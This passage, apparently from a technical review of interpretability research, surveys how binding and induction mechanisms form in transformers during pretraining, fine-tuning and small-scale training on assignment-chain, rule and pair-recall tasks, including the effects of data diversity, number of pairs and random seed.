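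OLMo appears to form its induction heads later than Pythia. Models of different sizes may therefore form these heads at similar token counts within the Pythia family, but not across families. All three models still formed them within about the first 2 percent of training. Xu had only one training run of each model, so the differences could be partly due to chance.

The table counts OLMo's previous-token heads as present only once there are thirty of them. Induction heads need information about preceding tokens, but a few previous-token heads may be enough to supply it. The date in the table seems too late for induction because it marks when this kind of attention became common, which may be after it first became available.

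Xu also found that the heads responsible for induction changed during training, with only about a third overlap between the first and final sets in each model. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads had almost completely lost the induction pattern by the end of training. Disabling one of them still reduced accuracy on the random sequences by 3.1 percentage points, because it now detected repeated tokens, which is part of induction. Disabling early induction heads in Pythia that had come to attend mainly to the first token had no such effect. Identifying heads by their attention pattern alone can therefore miss some that a mechanism still depends on.

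### Why these heads are not yet binding

Previous-token and induction heads could be parts of a binding mechanism. A previous-token head can copy a name into the state at the next position. This might be why Feng and Steinhardt found binding information at the token after a name as well as at the name. The lexical mechanism also relies on induction.

But the standard induction test only requires a model to copy the token that came right after A, whereas in the capitals task several words separate Bob from Thailand. Neither previous-token attention nor simple copying provides the order labels or pointers that models use in longer lists. The John and Mary task doesn't need them either, since the model can answer by choosing the name that appears only once.

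The timing also suggests that induction heads aren't enough. Pythia 1B has strong induction heads after 6 billion tokens of training, yet Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters finish training with a capacity of only 3 to 6 pairs. Researchers can see exactly when a binding mechanism forms in small networks trained directly on associative recall, but Li and Webb note that it is unclear how this process works in large models trained on mixed data in several stages.

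### Fine-tuning and the Llama circuit

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further on narrower data, such as conversations or code. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) asked whether this changes how a model binds. They compared Llama-7B with three versions of it that had been trained further: Vicuna-7B on conversations, and Goat-7B and FLoat-7B on arithmetic. Goat's training changed only a small set of added weights, while FLoat's changed the whole model.

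The texts describe seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F", and end with "Box F contains the". Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama and worked out the function of its main parts:

1. Some heads at the earlier mention of the queried box collect information from the surrounding words.
2. Heads at the box's letter in the question use this to identify the place of the right object.
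3. Other heads pass that place to the last position.
4. A final group attends to the object at that place and copies it to the output.

To check what the heads carry, Prakash and colleagues ran the model on one text but replaced the heads' outputs with those from a second text, which had different boxes and objects. When they replaced the outputs of the middle two groups, the model answered with the first text's object at the position the second text had asked about. When they replaced the outputs of the final group, it answered with the second text's object. The circuit is an early example of the positional mechanism.

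They then tested the same 72 heads in the other three models, fixing all other heads at their average outputs. Guessing among the seven objects would give an accuracy of 0.14.

| Model | Further training | Whole model | The 72 heads | Share recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 97% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic | 0.82 | 0.73 | 89% |
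| FLoat-7B | arithmetic | 0.82 | 0.72 | 88% |

Random sets of 72 heads got almost nothing right. In the arithmetic models, Goat and FLoat, the original 72 heads alone were more accurate than the whole of Llama, but they did not account for all of the improvement. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in these two models from scratch, they found about 175 heads in each, including most of the original 72. The additional heads had the same functions as the original ones.

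Prakash and colleagues also copied the outputs of the final group from Goat or FLoat into Llama, which raised Llama's accuracy to the level of the fine-tuned models. This worked because Goat and FLoat started from Llama's weights, and further training had left the coordinates mostly intact. Because of this shared origin, the agreement between these four models is evidence that binding survives fine-tuning, but it does not show that separately trained models converge on it.

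Gao and Gao found something similar in their labelling task, where the heads that performed retrieval in a base model still did so after instruction training. Zhou's fourteen models include base and instruction-tuned ones, and both kinds represent questions by the order of facts.

### Training on code and arithmetic

Fine-tuning on arithmetic helped less on a different version of the task. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, tested Llama-7B and FLoat-7B, a version of it fine-tuned on arithmetic, on texts that list the contents of seven boxes and then describe objects being moved, added or removed. When nothing had happened to the box in question, Llama was right 98 percent of the time and FLoat 89 percent. After at least one change to the box, Llama was right 4 percent of the time and FLoat 6 percent.

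The wording probably explains much of the difference. Kim and colleagues wrote "Box 0 contains the car" in both the description and the answer format, so a model could find the object by matching the words before it. Prakash and colleagues had put the object first to prevent this. Arithmetic training may help a model that must rely on position in the list but do little for one that can copy a matching phrase. FLoat is also the model in which Dai and colleagues found a stronger response to shifts in order. They attributed this to code training, but FLoat's additional training was on arithmetic.

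Kim and colleagues compared base models with versions trained further on code. The code training clearly helped DeepSeek and the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The gains were small for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and for Gemma, and on most of the harder questions neither the base nor the code-trained version of these two models beat a simple random baseline. Training on more code may also have produced larger gains, since DeepSeek-Coder received 2 trillion additional tokens and Code Llama 500 billion.

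These gains are mainly evidence about updating. Questions about unchanged boxes require only binding, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was already near its maximum on them before additional code training. At 13 billion parameters, code training helped with unchanged boxes too. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that models tend to gather the relevant changes when asked about a box, rather than keep a full record of every box as they read. A model could therefore get better at gathering changes while still binding the original pairs exactly as before.

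The comparisons also don't completely isolate the effect of code, because the code models had more training in total and no comparison model was trained on the same amount of additional ordinary text. Kim and colleagues found no consistent benefit from mathematics, but one of the mathematics datasets was about a hundred times smaller than Code Llama's code data.

### Instruction training and preferences

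In the same study, training models to follow instructions helped base models, especially smaller ones, but sometimes helped and sometimes hurt code models. The best result, 65 percent on boxes with at least one change, came from an instruction-trained Code Llama with 70 billion parameters. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that instruction training improved models' explicit answers about entities in stories but not an implicit measure of tracking. It also reports entity tracking in base models with fewer than a billion parameters. Some of the improvement may therefore be in how a model uses or reports a binding it had already made.

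The sweep by Ravulapalli and Chadha includes four stages of OLMo-2-7B: the base model, a version trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), one trained further on preferences between answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), and the final Instruct model. All four have a k* of 16. This measure is coarse, because the values reported for individual models are all 3, 4, 6, 10, 16 or 24. If those were the loads tested, a model whose recall fell halfway at 11 pairs would get the same score as one that reached 15. The later training stages could have changed OLMo-2's capacity slightly, or changed its binding mechanism, without changing k*.

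## A small transformer learning to follow variable assignments

To see how a binding mechanism forms, Wu and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on a single task and intervened on it throughout training. In this task, each variable is bound to a value, which can be another variable.

### The task

Each program has 17 lines. The first 16 lines are assignments, which set a letter equal to a digit or to a letter from an earlier line. The last line asks for the value of one letter. A shortened program might look like this:

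```
a = 4
b = a
c = 7
d = c
e = b
f = d
# f:
```

The network has to work out that f is d, d is c, and c is 7, so the answer is 7. This chain has three assignments, or hops. The chain from e through b and a to 4 is a distractor, because it doesn't affect f. Distractors can also branch off the queried chain, as the line "g = d" would here.

In the full programs, the queried chain has one to four hops, with each length about equally common. Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 programs and used 450,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 49,000 for testing. The network has 12 layers with 8 attention heads each, 37.8 million parameters and rotary position embeddings. Every character is a token, and the network was trained only on these programs and their answers, by predicting the next token.

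### Three phases of learning

Wu and colleagues divide the training run into three phases:

| Training steps | Accuracy | How the network chooses its answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | It gives a digit, but has no method for choosing which |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | rises to 56% | It gives the digit from the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | rises from 56% to over 99.9% | It follows the chain |

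Guessing randomly among ten digits would give 10 percent accuracy, so in the first phase the network has learned little more than that the answer is a digit.

The paper's text doesn't assign steps 14,000 to 34,000 to any phase, but its graphs mark step 14,000 as the start of the second major transition. The network may therefore have begun to follow chains well before step 34,000. By step 60,000, interventions on the new mechanism had a high success rate on one-hop programs.

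In the second phase, the network was right on over 90 percent of programs with the answer on line 1 and about 65 percent of those with the answer on line 2. The first line always contains a digit, because there is no earlier letter for it to refer to. That digit is often the answer because of how Wu and colleagues built the programs. Each later line had a 70 percent chance of referring to an earlier letter, chosen with probability proportional to the cube of its chain's length. A chain of three assignments was therefore 27 times as likely to grow as a chain of one, so long chains kept getting longer, and most of them started near the top. As a result, the network did better in this phase on long chains than on one-hop programs, whose answers can be on any line.

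Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, propose a reason why networks learn surface patterns before links between variables. The training signal that would raise an attention head's score for a token is proportional to the attention the token already receives, so a head that attends almost entirely to an easy cue gets almost no signal to attend to the right token. When they removed the training signal from tokens such as "=" and ";" in a small network, the network learned to use variables sooner. The same effect might also explain the long plateau at 56 percent, but they did not test the competing cue there, which is a digit in a particular place.

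### How the value moves along the chain

To find the final mechanism, Wu and colleagues used interchange interventions. They changed the digit at the end of the queried chain in a copy of each program, ran the model on the copy, and substituted states from that run into the run on the original program. If the answer changed to the new digit, the replaced state carried the value.

In programs that the first-line shortcut can't solve, the value moves through the right-hand sides of the lines in the chain in layers 6 to 9 and reaches the queried letter by layer 10. In the example above, the network copies the 7 in "c = 7" to the c in "d = c", then to the d in "f = d", then to the f in the question, and finally to the colon, where it gives its answer.

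A few attention heads perform most of this computation. The first hop depends mainly on head 6.5 (layer 6, head 5), with a smaller contribution from 7.7. Heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 carry out the second and third hops, and heads 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 move the value to the colon. Head 8.3 takes part in both the second and third hops. Wu and colleagues see this as evidence that the network represents the value similarly at each step, since the same head can read it in both cases.

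To get from the c in "d = c" to the 7, the model needs the state at the 7 to indicate that this is the value of c. Wu and colleagues found that the states at right-hand sides encode the digit and the letter on the left of the equals sign in separate subspaces. They reduced the 512 dimensions of the residual stream to 256 principal components, then trained sparse classifiers to select the components that best predicted each, which gave 10 for digits and 26 for letters. Swapping only the digit components between two programs had the predicted effect in 92 percent of cases, and swapping only the letter components did in 87 percent.

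This looks like induction applied several times in a row. The model links a variable to its value through the variable's name, rather than through an abstract binding ID of the kind Feng and Steinhardt found in LLaMA.

The network doesn't seem to keep a complete table of variables and values in one place. Wu and colleagues trained linear probes to read this table from the state at the end of each line. Even in the best layer, the probes found the right value for only 31 percent of the variables that had one, and got the whole table right 9 percent of the time. They conclude that the network tracks only the bindings it needs, but the states on the earlier lines can't depend on which variable the question names, because attention is causal and the question comes last. It seems more likely that the network prepares all the chains and leaves each binding on its own line.

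In four-hop programs, the interventions trace only part of the path. Their effect disappears after the second line of the chain, counting from the digit, although the network answers these programs correctly. Wu and colleagues attribute the weaker effects on long chains to the difficulty of following them, but that difficulty should also lower accuracy. The value may instead reach the question by more than one route, so that replacing a single state isn't enough to change the answer.

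### The first-line shortcut survives

The finished network still uses the shortcut for the first line. When a program has two or more hops and its answer is on line 1, the earliest layers move the digit straight to the colon without passing it along the chain. From the second phase to the end of training, replacing the state at the colon going into layer 2 changed the answer more than 80 percent of the time in programs with the answer on line 1. When the answer is on another line, the general mechanism overrides the shortcut in later layers.

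Wu and colleagues conclude that the network builds on its early heuristics instead of replacing them, which is true of the first-line shortcut but not the second-line one. The same kind of intervention showed that the network used the second-line shortcut only early in training and later followed the chain in those programs.

Test accuracy doesn't reveal the surviving shortcut, because both routes give the right digit when the answer is on line 1. The shortcut becomes visible when the length of the program changes. Wu and colleagues trained the network only on programs with 16 assignments, then tested it on programs with 2 to 25. Accuracy stayed high at all lengths when the answer was on line 2 or later, but when the answer was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs with fewer than 14 assignments or more than 17.

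A likely reason is that the network finds the first digit by its distance from the colon. Each assignment takes four tokens, so in training this distance was always 64, and rotary embeddings make a fixed distance easy to detect. The general mechanism could in principle handle these programs, but the shortcut had already solved them in training, so the network had little pressure to learn to follow chains back to line 1.

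### The LEGO task and a shortcut that seemed to disappear

In an earlier study of assignment chains, *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022) report that networks stopped using their shortcut. They trained the networks on shuffled assignments with plus and minus signs, such as "a=+1; d=-c; b=-a; c=+b". The network has to give the value of every variable, which here is 1 for a and d, and −1 for b and c. Most of their programs have 12 assignments. Each program is a single chain, so there are no distractors.

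The last variable in the chain is easy to recognise because it appears only once. Its value depends only on whether the number of minus signs is even or odd, so a network can get it right by counting them. In the example there are two, so d is 1. Networks trained from random weights got the last variable right earlier than almost all the others. Accuracy on it then dropped before rising again along with the rest. Zhang and colleagues infer that the networks had switched from counting to a method that works for every variable.

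Accuracy alone is weak evidence for this. Wu and colleagues' network also reached almost perfect accuracy, and only interventions and tests on programs of other lengths showed that it still used a shortcut. The two tasks differ in a way that could matter, because counting minus signs gives the wrong answer for many of the other variables in the same program, while the first-line digit is the complete answer to a large share of the programs in the later study. Counting would also fail with a second chain, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so distractor chains rule out that kind of solution.

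Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026), in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, give some evidence that a LEGO shortcut can persist. They trained BERT and ALBERT models on a series of related LEGO tasks. BERT has separate weights for each layer, while ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so it repeats one operation. ALBERT's attention mostly went from each assignment to the one before it in the chain. In BERT's later layers, attention concentrated on a single token in the first assignment, and this pattern remained, slightly weaker, after training on a second task. When the training data then combined the tasks step by step, ALBERT did about as well as if it had trained on the full combination from the start, but BERT did not. Redman and colleagues ran four seeds, and their evidence from attention patterns doesn't show that those patterns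 cause the answers.

Both LEGO studies found that ALBERT handled longer chains better than BERT. When Zhang and colleagues trained networks to give the values of only the first six variables in a 12-variable chain, BERT was only somewhat better than chance on the seventh, while ALBERT was almost perfect on the seventh and eighth. Pretraining BERT on ordinary text also helped a great deal. Much of this benefit seems to come from two attention patterns, one linking identical tokens and the other linking neighbouring tokens. A network first trained only to imitate these patterns on random data got much of the same advantage. Following an assignment chain needs both kinds of link, because the network has to find another mention of the same letter and then read what is on the other side of the equals sign.

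### Chains of up to 13 hops

Wu and colleagues checked in two ways that their network had not memorised its training programs. They trained another network without 10 percent of the possible letter-digit pairings, and it learned almost exactly as well, including on the missing pairings. They also tested the original network on chains of up to 13 hops, though it had trained on at most four. Accuracy stayed high at every length when the answer was below the first two lines. When the answer was on the first line, accuracy fell as the chains grew longer, as one would expect from the shortcut.

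Chains of five to eight hops test binding better than the longest chains do, because they leave room for a long distractor. If the programs with 13-hop chains also have 16 assignments, only three lines are left for distractors. A network could then do well by giving the digit that begins the longest chain, without checking whether the queried letter belongs to it.

It is also unclear how the mechanism handles 13 hops. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) describes a small transformer that learned to follow one hop per layer after a first layer of preparation. At that rate, 13 hops would take 14 layers. The network here has 12, and the heads known to carry the hops are in only four of them.

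Some layers must therefore cover more than one hop, unless the network uses a different method on long chains. Other networks show signs of this. Zhang and colleagues found that the number of layers needed for a LEGO chain grew more slowly than the chain's length. Jin, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, trained a small add-on at one layer of Qwen3-8B that let it follow much longer chains of assignments. Over the layers after the add-on, attention's reach up the chain grew from two lines to seven, so one layer could skip several hops. Wu and colleagues traced the value's path only in programs with up to four hops, so whether their network does something similar is an open question.

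### Six random seeds

Wu and colleagues repeated the training with five more random seeds. All six runs went through the same three phases, with transitions at similar points and small differences in speed. This is good evidence that the order of the phases isn't an accident of one run.

It is much weaker evidence that the six networks share a mechanism, because the comparison covers only accuracy over time and the interventions were all on the first network. We don't know whether the other five move values through the same layers, keep names and digits in separate subspaces, or still use the first-line shortcut at the end of training. Even their shared plateau is little evidence of shared circuits, since any network that answers with the digit from the first or second line will score about 56 percent on these programs, whichever heads it uses to find that digit. Chughtai and colleagues showed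 in arithmetic networks that changing only the seed can alter a network's representations.

In a related experiment, *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 59, where either number could be the value of a variable. The network learned to add plain numbers within about 5,000 steps. Its accuracy on variables then jumped between steps 5,300 and 5,400, when an induction mechanism formed, and around step 15,000 it corrected its remaining errors, which mostly involved the variable b. A second run had a similar learning curve, with the same jumps at different times, but the variable it was slowest to learn was k. Exoo and colleagues report the same attention patterns in other runs but analysed only one run in detail.

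These phases also differ from those in the 17-line programs. Exoo and colleagues' network had no stage of answering from a fixed line, probably because they inserted random padding to prevent solutions based on position. The sequence of guessing, shortcut and general mechanism therefore seems to depend on which shortcuts the data allow, rather than being the same for every transformer that learns to bind variables.

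### Why the programs say little about ordinary text

Wu and colleagues had to adjust their programs before a network would learn to follow chains. In early experiments with fewer distractors, shorter chains or a uniform choice of letters, networks could solve the task with shortcuts, such as giving the digit that belonged to the longest chain. The researchers fixed this by favouring long chains when choosing which one to extend. Most programs then contained several long chains, and the longest was often the wrong one. The same change also made the first-line digit such a good guess.

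The experiment shows that a transformer can learn a general binding mechanism when the data make most other solutions fail, but it doesn't show that ordinary text has this effect. Ordinary text has few long distractor chains, and a model can often guess which words belong together from how close they are or from general knowledge. The early experiments suggest that a network trained on easier data can end up relying on shortcuts, though a large collection of text may contain enough hard cases to prevent this.

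Models trained on text seem to learn something about assignments, but much less than this network. Zhao and Du examined Pythia-1.4B at three points in training and found that, in code, attention from a variable to the one it refers to formed later than the corresponding pattern did in sentences such as "The Alpha is the Bravo". Jin and colleagues tested 13 pretrained models on assignment chains and found that they could reliably follow only 1.4 to 3.6 lines.

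## How training data, number of pairs and random seed affect whether binding forms

Wu and colleagues' network learned to follow chains of assignments only after they changed the data so that most shortcuts failed. Li and Webb studied the effect of data more systematically by training 12-layer transformers the size of GPT-2 Small on data of varying diversity. They used an intervention to check whether each network had found an abstract solution. One of their tasks is about rules and the other is about pairs.

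### The rule task

Each prompt in the rule task has five words. The first three are an example of the pattern ABA or ABB, and the last two start a new example of the same pattern, which the network has to complete. After "cat dog cat sun tree" the answer is "sun", because the first example ends by repeating its first word. After "cat dog dog sun tree" the answer is "tree". Every prompt uses four newly drawn words.

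This is a simple form of variable binding, with A and B as the variables. To apply the rule to arbitrary words, the network has to detect whether the third word repeats the first or the second, and record the result as a role, A or B, that doesn't depend on the word. Li and Webb found three attention heads near the start of the network that do this.

Their role swap is a mean intervention on the state z at the third word. In each layer, they computed the average of z over ABA prompts, ê_A, and over ABB prompts, ê_B. On an ABA prompt they then replaced z, in all layers at once, with

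z − ê_A + ê_B

The word is still "cat", but its role should now be B, so a network that uses the role should answer "tree" instead of "sun". The averages use the same words in both roles, so word identity cancels out. The test prompts use new words.

### High accuracy without an abstract role

Memorisation could explain why a network does well on new prompts but has a low flip rate. With a vocabulary of 50 words, there are only 4,900 possible three-word examples, so each occurs about 400 times in the 2 million training prompts. A network could memorise which rule goes with each example and still get new prompts right, because a new prompt usually combines a familiar example with an unfamiliar ending. But adding an average role difference to the state at "cat" would not turn it into the state for another memorised example, so the answer would probably stay the same.

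With 500 words, each possible example occurs only about four times, and with 10,000 words about 99 percent of possible examples never occur, so memorising stops being useful. Li and Webb did not work out the steps of what they call a statistical solution, so it may not be exactly this kind of memorising.

The table gives the flip rates, which they generally measured when a network first reached 95 percent accuracy.

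| What they varied | Least diverse | Most diverse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Words tied to one role | all: near 0% | none: 98% |
| Vocabulary | 50 words: 0% | 500 words or more: near 100% |
| Rules, with 100 words | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |

We can learn little about binding from the result for 200 examples, because those networks memorised their training prompts and failed on new ones. In the other comparisons, accuracy on new prompts was high even where the flip rate was low.

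Tying words to roles creates a shortcut. If "cat" appears only as an A word, an example that ends in "cat" must follow ABA, and the network can identify the pattern without comparing the third word with the other two. Li and Webb tested for this shortcut by reversing the roles, so that words that had been only A in training appeared only as B. Networks trained on 100 words, each tied to one role, failed on the reversed prompts, but those trained on larger vocabularies passed even when every word had been tied to a role.

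The fall from 98 percent to near 0 is hard to compare with the other rows of the table. Li and Webb measured it on reversed prompts, which are a harder test. Also, when every word has a fixed role, ê_A and ê_B come from different words, so the words no longer cancel out and the swap changes more than the role. The comparison between two rules and ten is also hard to interpret. The two rules are three-word patterns and the ten are five-word patterns such as ABABA and ABCCC, so the prompts became longer as well as more varied.

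### A delayed change of mechanism

A flip rate that is low at 95 percent accuracy can rise with further training. When Li and Webb kept training the networks with 50 or 100 words, the flip rate rose sharply, but only long after accuracy had become high. With 50 words, reaching this rise took about 6.5 times as many steps as reaching high accuracy. With 500 words or more, accuracy and flip rate rose together.

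They compare this to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and starts to get new ones right only after much more training. But these networks already answered new prompts correctly before their mechanism changed, and only the intervention revealed the change.

Researchers often use weight decay to encourage grokking in networks trained on arithmetic. It shrinks the weights slightly at every step and so penalises solutions that need large weights. Li and Webb used no weight decay, so something else must have caused the change in their networks.

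A much smaller network, with two layers and about half a million parameters, skipped the statistical stage. Its flip rate was 96 percent when it first solved the 50-word task, compared with 0 percent for the 12-layer network, but it needed more steps to solve the task. Li and Webb suggest that it was too small for the statistical solution. If so, a larger network can have a less abstract solution than a smaller one at the same accuracy, at least on data with little variety. Feng and Steinhardt found the opposite in Pythia, where label swaps worked better in larger models, but those models had trained on text with a far larger vocabulary.

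Further training can also replace a general solution with a memorised one. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence was generated from one of K random tables giving the probability of each symbol after the previous one. A network can memorise the K tables and identify which one generated a sequence, or it can use a form of induction, estimating the probabilities from what followed each symbol earlier in the sequence. Induction also works for tables that were not in the training data.

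The networks memorised when the number of tables (K) was small, and abruptly learned the induction solution and kept it when K was large. In between, they learned induction first and then switched to memorisation. Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower boundary of this intermediate range to a race between circuits, and the upper one to a limit on how many tables the network can store and retrieve. Above the lower boundary, the time needed to learn induction did not depend on K. More diverse data therefore helped here by keeping the networks from memorising before they learned induction, rather than by speeding up induction.

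### How memorised answers slow induction down

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, derive how much memorising common word pairs hinders a network from learning induction, which here means finding a word's partner in the text. In their task, common words have a usual partner, as "Alan" might usually go with "Turing", but a particular text can pair "Alan" with something else. Rare words never recur across texts, so the network can't memorise their partners and has to use induction.

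Their two-layer network memorised the usual partners first. Once it had done so, the training signal for the induction circuit shrank to a fraction

f_r + (1 − f_r) · f_v

of its original size. Here f_r is the share of questions about rare words, and f_v is the share of questions about common words whose partner in the text is not the usual one. If both are 10 percent, the fraction is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The memorised answer is already right for the other 81 percent of questions, so they produce almost no error for the network to learn from. The formula is exact only in the limit of complete memorisation and a very large vocabulary.

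Musat and colleagues also show that repeating the relevant pair b times in a long text makes the signal for induction about b times as strong. Both results help explain why models learn induction so readily in experiments that use a new pairing in every prompt. These experiments leave the model nothing to memorise, which is rarely true of ordinary text.

### The pair-binding task

In Li and Webb's pair-binding task, the network should complete "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" with "tall". They intervened on the network's states at the last word, averaging them separately over questions about the first pair and questions about the second, then swapping the two averages. They estimated the averages from half of the entities and tested on the other half.

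The flip rate was 100 percent when any word could be an entity or an attribute, but 44 percent when each word was always one or the other. It was 23 percent with a vocabulary of only five words, and at or near 100 percent with every larger vocabulary tested. Architecture made much less difference than data in both tasks.

The two low figures don't show that those networks had a weaker version of the same mechanism. If the intervention only made a network choose at random between the two attributes, the flip rate would be 50 percent. A random choice among five words would give 20 percent. Five words also allow at most 800 different prompts, few enough for a network to memorise.

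Fixed roles reduce the flip rate less here than in the rule task, probably because they provide less information about the answer. Even if "Bob" is always an entity, that doesn't determine which attribute belongs to Bob. Ordinary text is close to the fixed-role condition, since people's names are seldom also the names of countries or foods. Yet Feng and Steinhardt's swaps worked almost perfectly on names and countries in LLaMA-30b, so fixed roles evidently don't prevent binding labels from forming in a model trained on varied text.

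A high flip rate in this task doesn't show what the label means, because the two averages differ only in whether the question concerns the first or the second pair. The label could be the pair's place in the list, as in the positional mechanism, since with two pairs order alone is enough to answer every question. Li and Webb found that two heads in the first layer carry the label.

### Questions missing from the training data

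In *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers*, Ootani (2026) tested whether a network can combine an object and a property that it has learned about separately. The networks have only 6,000 to 10,000 parameters. Each scene has one object on the left and one on the right, each with one of four colours and one of four shapes. This gives only 256 possible scenes, so Ootani could test them all.

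During training, the networks answered questions about the colour of either object and the shape of the left one, but never about the shape of the right one. When tested on that shape, their average accuracy over 20 seeds was between 15 and 23 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. This was true whether the scene was given in words, as a separate code for each property, or as a vector that mixed the properties. Larger networks, other learning rates and longer training didn't help.

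Many of the networks gave the shape of the wrong object. For one of the input codes, when the two shapes differed, they answered with the left-hand object's shape 87 percent of the time. A linear probe could read the right-hand object's shape from the same networks' final states with 95 percent accuracy. To check what controlled the answer, Ootani changed one shape at a time. The answer matched the new shape in 86 percent of cases when the left-hand shape changed, but in only 22 percent when the right-hand one did. The networks had therefore encoded the right-hand object's shape but bound the question to the left-hand object.

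The form of the input began to matter once training included a few of the missing questions. With 20 percent of them included, accuracy on the rest rose to between 82 and 96 percent for inputs from which a linear classifier could easily read the properties, but only to 48 percent for a heavily mixed vector. Among four vectors of equal length, accuracy still fell from 93 to 34 percent as the share of properties that a linear classifier could read fell from 95 to 53 percent, so the mixed vector's shorter length does not explain its low accuracy.

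Ootani first reported that a network also benefits from sharing parameters between properties, but withdrew this claim in a revised version. The advantage disappeared when the scene had its own position in the sequence instead of being added to every token.

These networks could answer every training question by looking up one fixed part of the scene, so training didn't reward a more general way to combine objects and properties. Their zero-shot failure is therefore weak evidence about models trained on many kinds of question. It does show that a network can fail to learn binding even when it's given all the necessary information in a clean form.

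### More pairs take longer to learn

Besides testing finished language models, Ravulapalli and Chadha trained small transformers, with 1.3 to 5 million parameters, directly on their recall task. They measured how many training steps a network needed before it first succeeded with K pairs. The median times in two independent implementations gave these fits:

t ≈ 766 · K^2.58

t ≈ 667 · K^2.12

Doubling the number of pairs multiplies the time by 2^2.58, or about 6, in the first implementation and by 2^2.12, or about 4.3, in the second. For four pairs, the fits give about 27,000 and 13,000 steps. Ravulapalli and Chadha settled the first fit before they looked at the second set of runs, which makes it more credible that the time grows as a power of the number of pairs. The exponent is much less certain, because only two runs in the second set succeeded with eight pairs, and without them the second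 exponent falls from 2.12 to 1.7.

Both fits also leave out every run that failed within its training budget, which can bias the exponent in either direction. Suppose the median run needs 1,000 steps to learn two pairs and 6,000 to learn four. If all the two-pair runs succeed but half of the four-pair runs run out of steps, the successful four-pair runs might have a median of 3,000. Learning four pairs would then seem to take three times as long as learning two, instead of six. But if most of the failures are two-pair runs, perhaps because their budget was much shorter, the successful two-pair runs might have a median of 500, and the factor would seem to be 12. Ravulapalli and Chadha conclude that the power law describes only successful runs.

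Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived a similar exponent for a simplified two-layer transformer that learns to recall labels from a list. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, an earlier paper from much the same group as the work on memorised partners, they proved that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the length of the text. If the list is twice as long, the head takes about four times as long to emerge. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero and that only three quantities can change: attention to the previous token, matching by key, and copying to the output.

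The agreement with the measured exponents is encouraging but loose. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's task, adding pairs also lengthens the text, so their fits can't separate the effects of the two.

### What changes with the random seed

A random seed sets a network's starting weights and often the order of its training data. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's small transformers, the seed strongly affected whether recall formed at all. The success rates for 24 seeds had about nine times the variance expected by chance if the seed made no difference. Because some seeds consistently succeed more often than others, a comparison of two training settings should use the same seeds for both.

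The timing seems steadier in larger language models. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) tested six combinations of batch size and text length with three seeds each, and found that induction heads emerged at similar points across the seeds for each combination. The small transformers may be more sensitive because many were close to the limit of what they could learn within their budget.

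The location of the heads is much less stable. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained a 127-million-parameter language model three times. The layers started with the same weights each time, but the token embeddings, data order and tokenizer differed. All three runs developed induction heads, but no two had one in the same place.

When the layers had already been trained on English and only the embeddings and output weights were reinitialized, the induction heads appeared in nearly the same places in every run, because they had formed in the earlier training. This is a simple explanation for why Prakash and colleagues found that Llama and versions of it trained further use the same heads.

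Musat and colleagues examined how induction comes to form in one pair of layers rather than another. Induction needs two attention heads in different layers, so a network with three layers and one head in each can form it in layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. They trained several thousand such networks on the same recall task, varying the starting strength of two of the possible connections between layers.

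All three circuits do the same job, and the starting strengths determined which one formed. Near some boundaries, a tiny change in strength was enough to change the outcome. But the circuit with the strongest start did not always form. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 formed only when a connection belonging to the circuit in layers 2 and 3 was also strong. Musat and colleagues suggest that the circuit in layers 2 and 3 suppressed the one in layers 1 and 3, which allowed the one in layers 1 and 2 to form. They confined training to seven directions in weight space, so a real network, with many more heads and possible circuits, should be even harder to predict.

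This is consistent with the result from Fittschen and colleagues, where the heads formed in different places across runs even though the layers started with identical weights. The embeddings and data differed between runs, and either difference could change the outcome of such a competition.

The task and its data therefore seem to determine what kind of solution forms more than where in the network it forms. In Li and Webb's experiments, which used three to five seeds for each setting, diverse data led to average flip rates near 100 percent, so the abstract role or label must have formed in nearly every run. How long this takes depends largely on the number of pairs. The seed determines which heads carry out the binding and, in a small network with a limited training budget, can determine whether binding forms at all. Nobody has yet compared the balance of positional, lexical and reflexive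 lookup across language models that differ only in their seed, so that balance could depend on the task and data or on the seed.

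## Binding in transformers, state space models and networks without attention

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from transformers, so the models might share a binding mechanism only because they all use attention. Testing this requires networks that carry earlier entity-attribute pairs forward in some other way. Arora and colleagues trained seven architectures on one recall task, and Li and Webb trained a network without attention.

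### How each architecture carries information forward

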